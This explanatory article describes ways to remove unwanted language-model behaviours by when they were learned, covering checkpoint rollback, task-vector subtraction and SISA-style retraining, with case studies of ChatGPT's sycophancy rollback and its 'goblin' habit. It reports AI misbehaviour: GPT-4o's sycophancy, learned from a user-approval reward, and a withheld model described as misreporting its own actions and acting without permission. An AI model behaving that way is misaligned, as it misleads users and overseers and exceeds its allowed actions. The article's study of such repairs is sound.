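# Removing behaviours according to when in training they were acquired

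## What it means to remove a behaviour by its date of learning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it by running text through it, measuring how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that it predicts slightly better. Those numbers, often billions of them, are the model's weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input, which change with every word. Removing a behaviour by its date of learning means using the history of training, especially the copies of the weights that developers save along the way, to undo something unwanted that the model learned. This relies on a guess that if the model learned the behaviour during one stretch of training, whatever produces it lies in the weight changes from that stretch.

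*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and each starting from the weights produced by the previous phase. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and code. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and instructions, and then a short stage on long documents. Post-training turned the resulting model into an assistant. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; this is usually called instruction tuning when the examples pair requests with good responses. The next steps were preference optimisation, which trains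 on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts when they score well.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. Developers keep checkpoints for experiments and to recover from crashes, as Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Past* (2025). An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the main weights stay frozen, as in LoRA. Removing the adapter removes whatever the model learned in it, so this is the easiest case, but most training changes the main weights.

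### Why not train again

The obvious remedy for a bad behaviour is to remove the data that caused it and repeat the training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluated model on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Roughly 47 of those days went to pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage, and 9 to post-training. Fixing a fault that entered during post-training therefore takes days, while fixing one from early pretraining means repeating nearly the whole run, because each later stage has to run again on the new base.

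The second pass also involves more than rerunning the same steps. The Olmo team ran its post-training stages several times to find good settings for its particular base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 8.34 million GPU-hours of training compute, 82% of it on experiments, failed runs and tuning. For every post-training stage, that share was above 91%. A developer who repeats a known recipe avoids most of this extra compute, but probably not the tuning that a changed base model requires.

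Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, a tenth of its spending on research compute. Epoch AI also estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

Developers mostly train the model further instead. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this habit "fix it in post", after the film-making phrase, and argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour before patching it. Removal by date is still a repair after the fact, but it at least requires knowing when the model learned the behaviour.

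### Four dates for one behaviour

The date a model learned a behaviour can mean when the relevant training data first appeared, when it last appeared, when the model first showed the behaviour, or when the behaviour began to survive unrelated fine-tuning. In an invented example, a company trains a customer-service model over twelve weeks. In week 2, the pretraining data first includes web pages with the company's old refund deadline of 14 days, although the deadline is now 30. These pages last appear in week 7. In week 9, instruction tuning teaches the model to answer customers, and it tells one for the first time that they have 14 days. At this point, a day of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations removes the habit. In week 11, preference optimisation rewards short answers that give a definite figure. None of its conversations mentions refunds, but afterwards the same unrelated fine-tuning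 no longer removes the habit.

The model was first trained on the data in week 2 and last trained on it in week 7. The behaviour first visibly appeared in week 9, and from a point in week 11 onwards it survives further training. A developer who dates the behaviour by its visible appearance would return to the copy from week 8. That copy does not misquote the deadline, but only because it does not yet answer customers, and instruction tuning will immediately bring back the 14-day misquote. A developer who dates the behaviour by first exposure returns to week 1 and loses almost the whole model.

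The gap between first and last exposure matters because early learning fades. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions during only one part of the run. A model given these texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. A model given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than one given the same texts throughout the run.

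However, fading does not continue at a steady rate. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand extra documents and compared the result with the official model, which had not seen them. Documents from the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. The team then put both models through the full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect across documents remained. Post-training therefore erased less of the documents' effect than the rest of midtraining had erased for the early ones. Both experiments measure how well a model predicts particular texts, which is simpler than a behaviour. Even for texts, recency is not the only factor, as Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that models absorb text most readily about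 10 to 20% of the way through training.

The date when a behaviour visibly appears is the one developers can measure most directly, by running the same test on successive checkpoints. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. They took 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, presented a verdict on a short moral story as the model's own answer, and had the user disagree. Their score is how much the disagreement raises the probability that the model drops the verdict, compared with a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, which introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B was fairly resistant until supervised fine-tuning,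 which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27.

The three models therefore learned the same behaviour at three different points, and in most of the lineages it appeared before post-training, the stage usually blamed for it. However, which stories a model gives way on is separate from how often it gives way, and that pattern does form in post-training. In six released models, predicting the pattern from the model's own preference-optimisation checkpoint removed 85 to 98% of the error left after accounting for answers given without pressure. Predicting it from the base model removed at most 15%. In a lineage where the behaviour came before post-training, undoing post-training would change which stories the model gives way on, but much of the behaviour would remain.

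Durability is the hardest of the four to see. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text mixed with varying amounts of a music dataset. They then trained all the models on the music data until they stopped improving, and the models performed about equally well on it. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen music data during pretraining retained more of that performance. The study was about abilities developers want to protect, but the experiment doesn't depend on the ability being wanted. An unwanted habit learned early may be just as durable, while looking no different from a less durable one.

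### Going back, mixing and subtracting are one operation

Write θ for all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, θ_before for the checkpoint at the start of a stage and θ_after for the one at its end. The checkpoint difference, θ_after − θ_before, is everything that the stage changed. Most removals by date subtract some multiple α of it:

θ(α) = θ_after − α(θ_after − θ_before)

| α | Result | Usual name | A weight that the stage moved from 2.0 to 2.6 |
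|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ_after | no removal | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | midpoint of the two checkpoints | weight interpolation | 2.3 |
| 1 | θ_before | return to the earlier checkpoint, or rollback | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | a point beyond θ_before | subtraction, or negation | 1.7 |

Rollback is the familiar one; OpenAI did it with GPT-4o in 2025. Subtraction looks like a different idea because its inventors describe it from the other end. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a base model on a task, call the resulting weight change the task vector τ, and subtract λτ from the base model to make it worse at that task. In the notation above, the base model is θ_before and τ is the checkpoint difference. Setting α = 1 + λ gives

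θ_after − (1 + λ)τ = θ_before − λτ

which is exactly their edited model. Subtracting λ task vectors from the base is therefore the case α = 1 + λ: undo the fine-tuning completely, then carry on in the same direction. Since no training ever visited the weights out there, Ilharco and colleagues choose λ on held-out data and measure the edited model on control tasks, which have nothing to do with the removal, to see what else it has damaged.

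Training also does not follow the straight line between two checkpoints, so the midpoint at α = 0.5 is generally a different model from the checkpoint saved halfway through the stage. The halfway checkpoint is at a disadvantage because it was saved before the end of the run, when developers normally make the updates smaller. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken from a longer run at 20 or 40 billion tokens did not match models trained to completion on the same number of tokens. It is therefore better to roll back to the end of a stage than to the middle of one.

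The methods really come apart in two situations. One is when the stage at fault was not the last. Suppose training went from θ₀ to θ₁ in the bad stage and from θ₁ to θ₂ in a good one. Rollback to θ₀ throws away both. Interpolation between θ₀ and θ₂ dilutes both. Subtracting only the bad stage's change gives

θ₂ − (θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (θ₂ − θ₁)

or the old checkpoint plus the good stage's change. This seems to be just what the developer wants, but training worked out the good stage's change for a model that stood at θ₁. Starting from θ₀ it would have arrived at a different one. And where the good stage had already pushed a weight back, the subtraction pushes it too far.

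In the other situation, the developer estimates the vector separately. Rezaei and colleagues take a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the unwanted data, fine-tune it on that data alone, and subtract the resulting change in weights, suitably scaled, from the final model. Because this vector is not the difference between two checkpoints of the original run, it need not contain everything else the model learned in that stage. However, it is only an estimate of the data's effect, made at a different point in training from when the model originally learned from that data.

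### When a date is a usable handle

Unlearning is the removal of training data's influence from a finished model. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. Collateral loss is any wanted ability or behaviour that the removal damages. The strictest standard, retrain equivalence, requires the unlearned model to behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact by requiring the squared difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over a set of test inputs, to be no larger than some small number ε.

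That standard is about data, and a behaviour can have more than one source. If the company in the example retrained without its old refund pages, the model might still give 14 days because that figure is also on a competitor's pages. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the standard, but customers would still get the old answer.

For behaviours, then, the date of learning is a usable handle under three conditions:

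1. The behaviour arose within a known interval of training.
2. The developer can keep, or cheaply restore, whatever is wanted from that interval.
3. Later training neither built on the behaviour nor copied it.

Identifying the interval in which a model learned a behaviour requires checkpoints from before and after it, and a test for the behaviour that works on both. The date cannot be taken from someone else's model, as the three sycophancy dates show. Outsiders can rarely find the date themselves, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Only the developers can use the method on those models.

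Removing a bad behaviour while keeping the good ones is difficult because the difference between two checkpoints includes both good and bad changes. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the previous checkpoint. A developer who traced a bad behaviour to that stage and rolled it back would lose those gains until a corrected training run restored them.

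Developers can deliberately build later training on an earlier stage. The Olmo team put its plain assistant through the fine-tuning stage meant for the reasoning model, because this improved the assistant's mathematics and code, and then ran the assistant's own post-training. Subtracting that first stage now would remove something the later stages were built on. Later training can also copy behaviour from an earlier stage, which is easier to overlook. Post-training data often includes text written by other models or by an earlier version of the same model. If the customer-service model had drafted sample answers in week 9 and the company had fine-tuned on them in week 10, the 14-day deadline would have a second date of learning, and removing what the model learned on the first date would leave what it learned on the second.

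## Going back to an earlier model: ChatGPT's sycophancy and its goblins

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to an updated version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Monday OpenAI was moving everyone back. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, launched and withdrew the update.

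### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, researchers often test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety or whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

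The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. Now suppose another change, just as harmless when tested alone, adds a second signal with the same scores as the ratings and another 20% of the total. The flattering answer then scores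 higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the user data, and later described this as the wrong decision.

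According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem before launch. The candidate, internally named HH, had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

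### The return to the March version

Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. A new prompt takes effect quickly because it doesn't change the weights, but this also means the model keeps the tendency it learned. On Monday, OpenAI began fully reverting to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

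The rollback took only a day because OpenAI already had a working model from before the update. It did not have to train anything or find the cause first. Even after the rollback, OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams involved blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

Going back to the earlier model also removed all the update's improvements. OpenAI names improvements in the use of feedback, in memory and in the freshness of the data, "among others". It does not report how much was lost, for instance how much better the April model had been on recent events.

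The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, also showed some sycophancy. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, though he said there were "some very good parts". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI went no further back because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, and it did not want to lose those gains.

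The rollback therefore removed the sycophancy that the April update had added and left the rest. OpenAI preferred the March gains to a less sycophantic model, and that choice is the only sign in this story of what is lost by going back. Going back further might not have been enough anyway, since most of the open models that Huang and Cai tested had become sycophantic before post-training began.

Some sycophancy remained after the rollback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users through that spring and summer. This lasted until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though it did not link the cases to particular versions of the model. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy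 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to go beyond the rollback by changing training and by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction in how it uses feedback.

OpenAI does not say whether it trained the April model from the March model's weights or started post-training again from an older base. This makes no difference to a rollback, since the March model exists either way. It would matter for a partial return made by averaging the two models' weights, because the difference between them might not come from a single stretch of training.

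The closest later case is a release that OpenAI cancelled. Before April 2025, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress and had not blocked launches over them. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. In September 2026, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. The model had also become less lazy, so good and bad changes had again come together. But because it had not been released, OpenAI could give up the improvement without taking it away from users.

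### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which was sillier than its sycophancy but proved harder to remove. OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include both words. "Goblin" was 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

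Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. The prompt's instruction to use playful language could have caused some of the difference on its own.

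To find out what training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The model had learned a way of writing in one setting and used it in others.

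Up to this point the habit could still have had a single date, the reinforcement learning stage with the faulty reward. But some of the answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them picks up their verbal tics along with everything else. It then writes still more text with the same tics, some of which can become training data in turn. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

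OpenAI does not report training GPT-5.5 both with and without those examples, which would show how much this copying mattered. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy, which fits the copying explanation. However, GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so in Codex OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's request. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line forbids mentioning the creatures it lists unless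 they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The habit is still in the weights, so anyone who wants the goblins back can use a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without the line.

Going back to a saved model would have helped little here. GPT-5.4 had the habit too. A copy of GPT-5.5 from just before reinforcement learning would already have been trained to imitate the creature examples in supervised fine-tuning. A copy from before fine-tuning would not yet have been an assistant, and turning it into one with the same data would have brought the habit back. A model from before GPT-5.1 might have shown less of the habit, though OpenAI thinks it may have started earlier, and going back that far would have meant losing several releases' worth of improvements to remove a verbal tic.

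The April increase in sycophancy was different because OpenAI withdrew the model within days, probably before much of its writing could become training data for another model. In the goblin case, several months passed between the first clear sighting of the habit and the discovery of its cause. By then later training had copied the habit, so it no longer met the third condition for using a date.

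Filtering the data removes examples that contain the words, but other examples may also pass on the habit. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines an effect that Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. A model prompted to be obsessed with cats, for example, continues sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers alone, sometimes becomes fond of cats too. If the habit of mentioning goblins could spread this way, a search for "goblin" would miss the examples that spread it.

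How worrying this is depends on the fine-tuning method. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the adapter method. If that is right, a developer who trains the main weights has less reason to worry. However, researchers have also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so the paper concentrates on open models.

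### Going back and training forward again

A developer who wants to remove the cause and keep later improvements can go back to a clean checkpoint and repeat the training from there without the bad data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents a training scheme designed for this, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated). It was meant to let companies honour requests to delete personal data, as privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR require.

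SISA divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one independently. The system then combines the models' outputs by vote. Each shard is further divided into slices. Training begins on the first slice, then continues on the first and second together, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each new slice. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer finds its shard and slice, deletes the record, loads the weights saved before that slice was added, and resumes training from there. The other shards' models don't need retraining.

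The saved weights are essential because each update in training starts from the result of all the updates before it. A record in the second slice can therefore influence every later update, and Bourtoule and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate and remove that influence. Reloading the earlier weights avoids the calculation. If the developer follows the procedure correctly, it produces the same distribution of models as training that never included the record. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that repairing the damage from poisoned data doesn't require a standard this strict. Most unwanted behaviours don't require it either, because the aim is a model that behaves well, and a faint trace of the old data does no harm.

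The cost depends on how far back the fault lies. Take a training run of ten equal stages, with a checkpoint before each. If the fault is in stage 9, the developer returns to the end of stage 8 and replays two stages, the ninth without the bad data and the tenth as before. If the fault is in stage 2, the developer has to replay nine. In general, a fault in stage k means replaying 11 − k stages. SISA's own steps cost more towards the end, because each one trains on all the slices so far:

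| Stage or slice with the fault | Steps to replay | Share of the run, ten equal stages | Share of the run, SISA with ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 9 | 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 6 | 60% | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the run, the developer replays 55% of the run on average with equal stages and 70% with SISA's ten slices. More slices help only slightly. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing alone can never make retraining more than 1.5 times faster on average. A language model's training is closer to the equal-stage column because each stage mostly has its own data, but the stages are far from equal. Replaying all of Olmo 3's post-training, for example, would repeat only about 16% of the run.

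Storage is a smaller expense. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the extra numbers needed to resume training exactly take up several times as much. Storing even ten such copies costs little compared with training the model.

Replay requires much more retraining when the bad data is scattered, because the developer must return to a point before the earliest piece of it. If training has ten equal stages and one fault at a random place, the developer must rerun 5.5 stages on average. With three faults the average is about 8, and with five it is nearly 9. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly find that dividing training data into slices saves nothing once deletion requests far outnumber the slices. A developer faces the same problem when creature words are spread through several datasets.

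Most of SISA's speed comes from its shards, which language models probably cannot use. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 image categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images with the right category among the system's top five predictions fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. In a test with ten shards and 100 categories, starting from an already trained model kept the drop in that share below one point.

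Researchers still use SISA for classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to confine retraining to part of the system when removing a whole category. But a developer who split pretraining among 20 language models would have 20 weaker models. The main part of SISA that still applies to language models is saving the weights and keeping track of which data came after each save.

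Replay has a further difficulty in language models, because later training data can depend on what the model learned earlier. SISA's slices are fixed in advance, so slice 6 is the same whatever the model learned from slice 2. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own training examples, and a second run will produce different ones. Developers also reuse model-written text in later stages. Suppose a faulty reward in stage 2 teaches a model to mention goblins, and the developer has that model write examples for stage 6. The developer could return to the end of stage 1, correct the reward and replay the other nine stages, which would repeat 90% of the original run. The model would still learn to mention goblins in stage 6 unless the developer also filtered those examples or had the corrected model write new ones.

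## Subtracting a fine-tuning update, from toxic text to robot skills

Replaying training works only if the developer knows roughly when in training the fault arose and still has the data for every later stage. Task-vector negation requires neither, because it subtracts a weight change learned by fine-tuning on separate examples of the behaviour.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

Ilharco and colleagues tried this in 2022 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their procedure has four steps:

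1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8.
2. Take the copy's weight change as the task vector τ.
3. Subtract λτ from the original weights, trying strengths λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
4. Keep the largest λ that does little harm on a control task.

The control task was predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is still choosing between at each point. Lower is better, and the team accepted a rise of at most 0.5. To measure toxicity, they had each model write 1,000 texts after the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and ran an automatic toxicity detector on them.

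| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Copy trained to predict toxic comments worse (gradient ascent) | 0% | over 10 billion |

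The random change had no effect, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. Gradient ascent removed the toxic text but left the model unable to write. Subtraction worked less well on smaller versions of GPT-2. In the smallest, the share of toxic texts fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

The same team subtracted eight image-recognition skills, one at a time, from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The skills ranged from reading house numbers to sorting satellite photographs. In the largest CLIP model they tested, average accuracy on the removed skill fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

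The loss on ImageNet is small partly because of how the team chose λ. They took the largest value that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy, which ruled out a bigger loss. The experiment therefore measures how much of a skill they could remove within that limit. The limit applies to average accuracy over 1,000 categories, so an edit that reduced accuracy to zero on 40 of them could still meet it.

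Ilharco and colleagues found that negation works poorly when the fine-tuning in step 1 improves accuracy only a little. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on house numbers from 58.6% to 98.0%, and subtracting that vector brought it down to 6.7%. On a set of scenes such as churches and towers, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 82.4%, and subtraction lowered it only to 50.8%. They guess that a small gain gives a less clear direction of improvement, so the opposite direction is also less clear.

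This is a problem for anyone repairing a model, because further training can do little to strengthen a behaviour the model already shows strongly. GPT-2 wrote toxic text only 4.8% of the time, so there was plenty of room to make it worse. A model that flatters its users in most conversations would leave less room. For such cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggest using gradient ascent after all, but moving the original weights only part of the way towards the ruined copy. On the image tasks, this gave a better trade-off than ordinary negation.

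### Leaving out what the toxic vector shares with others

Fine-tuning on toxic comments probably teaches a model more than toxicity. For example, the model may get better at writing short, informal posts, and subtracting the whole vector would then damage that ability too.

Plain subtraction did cause wider damage in a larger language model. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful answers and subtracted the resulting weight change at full strength. The share of harmful answers to the fine-tuning questions fell from 57% to 35%, but perplexity on ordinary questions rose from 19.8 to 72.2.

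They did much better by changing what the copy learned before the subtraction. Besides answering harmful questions, the copy learned to give harmful answers that didn't match the questions, which made its harmful material more varied. It also learned to diverge from the original model on ordinary questions, because subtraction reverses that change and so pushes the model back towards its original answers. With both additions, harmful answers fell to 3% and perplexity on ordinary questions rose only to 24.9. Without the mismatched answers, the harmful rate was 28.5%.

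However, perplexity only measures fluency here. Liu and colleagues also scored how closely each edited model's answers to harmless questions resembled the original model's. The original scored 0.85 against itself, the model edited by plain subtraction scored −1.34, and the improved version scored −1.21. The improved version wrote fluently, but its answers still differed considerably from the original's.

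Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then edit the resulting vector. They compare the toxic vector with the task vectors of other fine-tuned models and subtract only the part it doesn't share with them.

In each layer, a task vector is a table of numbers that changes the layer's output in some directions and leaves others alone. Let P₁ be the operation that keeps only the directions the first vector can change, and P₂ the same for the second. A direction z that both can change comes through both operations intact:

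P₁P₂z = z

A direction that only one of them can change shrinks or disappears. In practice, two separately trained vectors never line up perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if it keeps at least 85% of its length. For two vectors, this means that their directions lie within about 23 degrees of each other. They then split the toxic vector into the part along the shared directions and the rest:

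τ_unique = τ − τ_shared

Suppose the toxic vector moves the model 3 units towards informal writing and 4 units towards insults, and a harmless chat model's vector also moves it towards informal writing. The developer subtracts only the 4 units towards insults, because the two vectors share the movement towards informal writing.

Damirchi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with two toxicity benchmarks, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. For comparison, they used seven fine-tuned models found online, trained on material that included physics books, Roman novels and instructions. The control score is the average of four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

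| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Control average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Minus the whole toxic vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Minus the unique part only | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two control scores because each benchmark had its own toxic vector. Subtracting the unique part removed far more toxicity than subtracting the plain vector and did about a third of the damage. The plain vector did badly on ToxiGen because its shared part began to harm the control tasks before the subtraction was strong enough to remove much toxicity.

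The models used for comparison determine which changes count as shared. With only two of them, the control scores fell fastest as the strength increased, and the full set gave the best balance. If one of the comparison models had learned to be rude, rudeness would count as shared and stay in the edited model. A related method, contrastive weight steering, cancels the shared changes by training a second copy on the opposite behaviour.

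### How hard to subtract

A higher strength removes more of the target, but the damage to everything else grows at a different rate. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) measured this trade-off while removing skills from models like CLIP. They also took the description of the skill from a different model than the one they edited. Ordinary task vectors don't allow this because the two models' weights do not correspond.

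To get round this, Park and Cho describe a skill by its effect. They take a set of images and captions and record how much fine-tuning changed the model's matching score for every pair. The resulting table has the same shape for every model. They then look for a change to the second model's last layer that would produce the same table with all the signs reversed. This weight change is specific to the model they are editing.

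They tried this on eight skills and every pairing of six model families, 240 combinations in all. The controls were ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On average, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Strength | Removed skill | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 35.2 points | 4.5 points | 6.7 points |

Subtracting the first half of the update removes 23 points of the unwanted skill and lowers the CIFAR-100 score by one point. Subtracting the second half removes another 12.2 points and lowers CIFAR-100 by 3.5. Past strength 1, the edit stops being selective, and the unwanted skill and the controls decline together. Near complete removal, eliminating the last eight points of the skill lowers the control by 25 points.

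Park and Cho also tried ordinary weight subtraction within a single model, which lowered its score on the target skill by 30.1 points. Its score fell by only 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. A developer who checked only ImageNet, the sole control in the original CLIP experiments, would have thought the edit almost harmless.

This result suggests that developers can reuse a description of a behaviour from another model, even though they cannot reuse the point in training when that model acquired it. So far this applies to models that match images or sounds with text. It is not clear what the equivalent table would be for a chatbot's flattery.

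### Removing one robot skill out of ten

An average over many categories or questions can hide the complete loss of one ability. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore checked every remaining skill separately in simulated robots. The robots run on vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The main policy could do ten tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack.

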